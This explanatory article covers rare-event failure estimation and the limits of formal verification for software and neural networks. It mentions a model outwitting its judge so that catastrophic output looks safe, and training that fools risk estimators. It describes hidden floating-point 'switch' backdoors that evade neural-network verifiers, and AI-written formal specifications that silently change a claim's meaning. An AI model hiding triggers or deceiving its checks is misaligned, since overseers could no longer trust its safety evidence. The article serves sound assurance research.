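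Evidence of safety requires an upper bound on the probability of failure, which still comes from sampling. For Phi-4, 12 harmless answers support a limit of 26%, and lowering it to one in a million would take millions of harmless answers. In principle, the tree also gives an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers found harmless. But 1,000 tokens are enough for only seven answers of 128 tokens, and most of the probability is usually spread over an enormous number of other answers.

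Each lower bound also applies to only one prompt, one temperature and one value of *K*. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts. This extension matters more than a tighter bound for any one prompt, because rewording a prompt can change *q* so much.

### When the judge is wrong

Researchers can't read millions of answers, so they use software to decide which are harmful. Most of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments use a list of forbidden words. In those experiments, they prove a bound on the chance that a listed word appears, and a refusal that repeats such a word counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues and Pernice and Aranguri use language models as judges, which can take context into account but make mistakes.

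False alarms distort a measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and a judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured failure rate is then about 100 times too high, and 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. People can correct this by reading the flagged answers. They can't correct for failures that a judge misses this way, because nothing distinguishes those failures from the millions of harmless answers.

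Searching for extreme results also tends to find outputs that the judge scores wrongly. Dorman and colleagues measured reading difficulty with a formula based on word and sentence length. Some of the stories it rated most difficult consisted largely of the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the formula treats as a very long word. The estimated probability of a high score may be right, but many of the high-scoring stories aren't advanced prose.

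Wu and Hilton suggest making a vague failure precise by defining it through a judge. For example, a model "writes buggy code" if GPT-4, asked whether the code has bugs, ends its response with "YES". Researchers could then estimate the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from the probability that the code has one. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* raises the more serious problem that a model more capable than its judge could find ways to make a catastrophic output look safe. Neither more samples nor a proof that relied on the same judge would correct that error.

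### Calculating from the weights

ARC's main programme aims to estimate failure probabilities from a network's structure rather than its observed behaviour. *Competing with sampling*, which describes its work in 2025, gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

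This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger makes all three true together, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC argues that a full explanation of the network would include this connection. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, about as long as the network's own description, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time.

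The explanation has to give reasons, even if people can't understand them. Suppose a network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, and there is a rough argument that its average output is 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of algorithm would adjust the estimate of 0 only for those 100 inputs, until it found a reason why the others would behave the same way.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself.

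*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC, May 2026) presents a method that beats sampling for networks of simple layers with random weights. The method passes an approximate description of the whole input distribution through the layers, rather than individual inputs. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU follows a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by 0.006. Later layers receive values that are no longer normally distributed, so the method also tracks the most important deviations from a normal distribution.

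According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, mechanistic estimation sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needs for the same accuracy on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With the arithmetic needed for *N* samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100*N*) to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised it for the hardware.

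The theoretical guarantee covers the average error over random weights in sufficiently wide networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. It also doesn't cover trained networks, because deviations that the method ignores can become important during training. The paper suggests that handling trained or deliberately chosen weights will probably require knowing how those weights were produced, which would fit the results on undetectable backdoors.

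Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The power-grid researchers trained networks in a similar way, but their worst-case bounds stayed valid however the networks were trained. An estimate may not stay accurate, because training could lower it by producing a network whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC therefore wants an estimator that remains accurate when networks are trained against it, which is much harder than being accurate on random networks.

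A *compact proof* guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model with less computation than checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The simplest proof runs a model on every list, which takes 16.8 million runs for four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof starts from an explanation of how the model finds the largest number and bounds how far the actual weights can depart from it.

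"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle was the many small deviations in the weights that follow no pattern. Suppose 10,000 of them each shift a score by 0.001 in either direction. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10. If they are treated as independent, the typical shift is estimated at only 0.1, because most of them cancel out. The smaller figure is probably closer to the actual shift for weights that arose by chance, but only the larger one holds if someone chose the weights so that the deviations add up.

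## What can still fail after a worst case has been proved, and how do tests help?

A worst-case proof holds for every input in its input set, provided that four premises are true:

- **Specification:** it rules out everything that would count as a failure.
- **Model:** the mathematical description of the program matches what the computer runs.
- **Trusted software:** the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and any compiler, library or runtime that the proof takes for granted works correctly.
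- **Input set:** it contains every input that the system will receive.

The proof can't establish any of these premises, and each has been false in at least one real project.

### Wrong requirements and missing inputs

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. For example, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how this happened. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was meant to send the commands. Both had faults, and the one judged healthier couldn't send anything. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning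 computer disregarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The rule for judging health was wrong, so a proof that the software followed its requirements would not have prevented the emergency.

Translating requirements into a formal language can add further errors. Rushby reports that when researchers ran mechanical checks on a number of specifications in the language Z, they found flaws in most of them.

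AI systems now write many specifications, and they can change a statement's meaning without warning. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the formal claim is vacuously true, and a checker will accept a proof of it. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

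A proof can cover too few inputs even if its specification is right. Researchers had verified the hill-climbing car in the rare-event experiments only for a starting speed of zero, and it sometimes failed when it started out moving.

### A verified zlib and an overflow in Lean

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and told it to look for bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105 million runs in total.

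The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but ZIP files of only 156 bytes caused two failures elsewhere:

- **In Lean's runtime**, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. A header that gives *n* as 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, makes this sum wrap round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then writes past the end of them. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this flaw, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.
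- **In the code that reads ZIP headers**, which nobody had verified. It believed a header that claimed a size of several exabytes, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The first failure undermines every Lean proof about a program that uses this part of the runtime. The second falls outside what the agents chose to prove. The round-trip theorem does not cover these files, because it applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can supply any file.

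The blogger compares this with earlier tests of the C compiler CompCert, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Programs that differ from their models

The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem about 239 fuzz tests use a model of a processor that runs one thread at a time. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal have the same limit. Many programs run several threads at once, and one thread may change data while another is reading it. Single-threaded models leave out every failure this causes.

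A proof about a design may also not apply to the programs based on it. Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers consistent, and researchers have proved it correct. Yet Antithesis, which sells a testing service, has found bugs in every major Raft implementation it tested. Many of these implementations deviate from the proof's assumptions, change the algorithm to make it faster, or add features the proof doesn't cover.

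Asking an AI system to model the actual code doesn't reliably solve this. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used program that contains Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

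### When a proved neural network rounds its numbers

Most proofs about neural networks leave out rounding. This can make a proved network fail in three steps:

1. The verifier treats the network as a formula over real numbers. It proves, for example, that the correct class leads every rival by at least one ten-millionth throughout the input set.
2. The deployed network usually stores each number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant decimal digits, and rounds the result of every operation.
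3. The rounding errors add up. If they exceed the proved lead, a rival class can win on an input that the verifier declared safe.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as *x* rises. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to 15.00000286 gives a result that 32 bits can't hold exactly. The computer rounds it up, so the denominator is slightly too large and the quotient too small.

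Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to fooling the network. Finally, they randomly altered the changed image's pixels by less than a millionth until rounding errors made the network misclassify it. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the network's calculations, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest implementation had the largest rounding errors and failed on 32 of the 64 images.

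CROWN was harder to fool because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten-digit images but none of the darkened versions. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they fooled CROWN too. They warn against simply proving robustness for a slightly larger neighbourhood as a safety margin, because the margin is not guaranteed to exceed the rounding error.

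*No Soundness in the Real World* describes a stronger attack of this kind. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in 64-bit arithmetic. The researchers built a neuron that calculates this sum and used it as a hidden switch. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

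Other switches depended on the order of additions, which can vary with hardware, software and the number of images processed at once. On one graphics processor, a network scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received batches of ten. Every verifier in the test detected that switch, but all of them, including versions of β-CROWN, missed the switch based on precision and the hardest one based on order. The hardest switch never activated in the eight environments tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

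A verifier that calculates exactly can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. It uses the same formula as CLEVER, but with a proved upper bound on the slope. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and a search at the distances researchers normally use found none.

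Murray then altered the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits. The change adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two steps almost exactly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

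Rounding is therefore a minor concern for these three networks as their developers trained them, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Murray calculates how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the neighbourhood, and requires the lead to exceed this amount as well. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the attacks refuted and takes milliseconds per image. A computer has checked the mathematics behind it, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no proof of correctness.

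Another approach is to verify the network's C code, using tools that model 32-bit arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong and most programs got no verdict. The tools had improved since an earlier version of the benchmark, but they were far from ready to replace verifiers that ignore rounding.

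### Checking the checkers

Rushby considers errors in proof checkers a much smaller danger than errors in specifications. All the major checkers had had flaws by 2009, but Rushby knew of no case in which a false theorem had been used elsewhere. One reason is that many checkers rely on a small kernel. HOL Light's kernel, for instance, has about 400 lines and has been proved sound using a stronger version of the same system.

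Larger verification tools have no such kernel, so their developers have to test them. The errors that are difficult to find are missed alarms, where a tool approves something false. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (Regehr and Livinskii, 2024) describes a search for them in Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisation has preserved the meaning of a piece of code. Regehr and Livinskii generated a random function, changed it slightly and ran both versions to confirm that they gave different results on some input, which meant that Alive2 should refuse to certify the change. This test and a second, systematic search found few errors, but they suspect that some remain in features that neither exercised much.

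Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) combined proof and testing in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, which studies VERAPAK, a verifier for neural networks. VERAPAK repeatedly divides the input set into smaller boxes, and if it lost one, it could declare an unsafe network safe. Davis and colleagues proved in Dafny that the boxes always cover the whole set and that the division eventually stops. But the proof uses real numbers, while VERAPAK's Python code rounds, so the last box might end just short of the set's edge. So they also wrote a fuzzer that generates valid inputs for the Python code and checks the results against the conditions proved in Dafny.

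### Do proofs leave too much to trust?

In November 2026, Keles argued that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the proved properties and every assumption the proof relies on. Earlier verified systems such as CompCert had years of peer review and still had bugs. Keles suggests that AI may since have increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can review. Some software, such as a user interface, may also have no single definition of correctness to prove.

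Keles partly agrees that proofs greatly reduce what people have to trust, citing proofs about machine code, the approach that Anthropic and Theorem used. These proofs remove the need to trust the compiler, and they use a single model of the processor instead of separate models of many programming languages. But they still rely on that model and on a description of how Linux runs programs, which Keles considers a huge amount to trust.

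The lean-zip case supports the reply, since 105 million runs found memory errors only outside the verified code. The trusted part is also easier to review when many proofs share it. A mistake in the processor model could affect all 239 of Anthropic's results, but it would only need to be corrected once. Specifications are harder to share because each program has its own purpose, so Keles's criticism applies most strongly to them.

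### Tests aimed at the premises

Tests can search for errors in each premise separately:

- **For the specification**, Rushby recommends trying to prove statements that should follow from it, and checking that statements that shouldn't follow produce counterexamples. If the specification is executable, people can also run it on familiar cases.
- **For the model**, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.
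- **For the checker**, testers can submit claims known to be false, as Regehr and Livinskii did.
- **For the input set**, engineers can have the running system check that each input meets the theorem's conditions, such as a maximum file size, and reject or record any that doesn't.

Antithesis used several of these methods on two Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp. Claude inferred a model from each library's code, and people reviewed the safety properties. The team ran each library and checked whether its model allowed every sequence of events that occurred. They alternated between running these tests and trying to prove the designs safe, and both revealed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. By the end, they had proved that the repaired designs were safe, and every test run agreed with the models. The proofs cover every behaviour of the models, but the evidence that the models match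 the code comes from testing.

A test can't reveal an error that its oracle shares. If the oracle for lean-zip were its formal specification, the tests could expose errors in the compiler or the runtime but not in the specification. To find specification errors, testers need an independent source, such as real files, another program or the people who will use the software.

### Multiplying two kinds of doubt

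Littlewood and Rushby describe a way to express the value of a proof as a probability. They call software *perfect* if it will never fail, however long people use it. This is a stronger condition than meeting a specification, which might be wrong. Since perfect software never fails,

P(failure) ≤ P(a fault exists) × P(failure | a fault exists),

where the last term is the chance that a faulty version fails on the next use. A proof is evidence that the first factor is small, and tests limit the second.

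They apply a similar idea to systems with a backup, such as Sizewell B, where a simple hard-wired system can shut down the reactor if the software fails to. For two complex programs, multiplying their failure probabilities doesn't give the probability that both fail, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases. But whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on which case arises. If the software fails on a fraction *p* of demands and the backup has a probability *r* of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most *pr*, even if an imperfect backup fails every time the software does.

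This calculation treats *p* and *r* as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for causes of failure that the two systems share. With 10^-3 for the software, 10^-2 for the backup and 10^-5 for shared causes, the total is 2 × 10^-5. Improving the first two figures to 10^-4 each would reduce their product a thousandfold, to 10^-8, but the total could not fall below the 10^-5 allowed for shared causes.

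### What 10,000 clean tests add to a proof

Suppose an assessor has studied a program's proof and is 99% sure that the program is perfect. The program then passes 10,000 independent tests drawn from the operational distribution. To calculate the probability that the next use will fail, the assessor also needs a prior for how often the program would fail if it had a fault, and there may be no evidence on which to base that prior.

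*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using the least favourable prior that is consistent with what the assessor believes. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out the version for software that may be perfect. If a faulty version fails with probability *x*, then after *k* clean tests the next use fails with probability

0.01 × *x*(1 − *x*)^*k* / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − *x*)^*k*).

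The assessor doesn't know *x*, so the aim is to find the value that makes this probability highest. For *k* = 10,000:

| Failure probability of a faulty version, *x* | Chance that it passes all 10,000 tests | Chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | 4.6 × 10^-10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.7 × 10^-7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.1 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 9.9 × 10^-9 |

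If *x* is large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if *x* is small, the fault rarely matters. The chance that the next use fails is highest when *x* is about 1 in 10,000, and even then it is at most about 4 × 10^-7.

With a uniform prior and no proof, the same tests limit the probability of failure to about 10^-4. The proof alone limits it only to 10^-2, because a faulty program might fail every time. Together, the proof and the tests give a limit about 270 times lower than the tests alone.

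The advantage is even clearer over a longer period. With the uniform prior, a program that has passed 10,000 tests has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in the next 10,000 uses. With a 99% prior belief that the program is perfect, that chance is at most 0.25%, and it stays below 1% however many uses follow.

A single failure invalidates this guarantee. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the failure shows the program is imperfect, and the assessor has not specified how often an imperfect program fails. The least favourable assumption is that it fails nearly every time. To claim anything after a failure, the assessor needs separate evidence that even a faulty program would probably fail rarely.

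Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the shape of a prior can matter when it gives no extra weight to the system being perfect. With a uniform prior, Littlewood and Wright's prediction about the next 1,000 demands requires 4,602 clean demands. Salako and Muhammad kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumed the worst case within each range. The same prediction then required 51,882 clean demands.

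### Where could 99% come from?

The most direct source would be the record of earlier programs that similar teams verified in a similar way. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses such operating experience. By the formula for clean tests, if 299 comparable programs had all turned out to be perfect, an assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such programs are imperfect. But long use without a failure doesn't prove that a program is perfect, so 299 failure-free records would be slightly weaker evidence.

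The other source is expert judgement about what could be wrong with the proof. Rushby suggests that, after thorough checks, an assessor could plausibly assign a probability of 10^-4 to errors in the formal statements, 10^-4 to gaps in the analysis and 10^-5 to an unsound checker. These add up to about 2 × 10^-4, far below 1%. However, showing even a 10^-4 rate from a track record would take about 30,000 comparable programs. Littlewood and Rushby use the more cautious figure of 10^-2 in their own example and concede that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

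An assessor would find it hard to defend being 99% sure that a program is perfect if the proof relies on an AI-written specification that nobody has reviewed. An assessor who is only 60% sure can still use the method, and 10,000 clean tests would limit the chance of failure on the next use to about 2 × 10^-5. But this result, like the others, requires an oracle that doesn't share the specification's mistakes.
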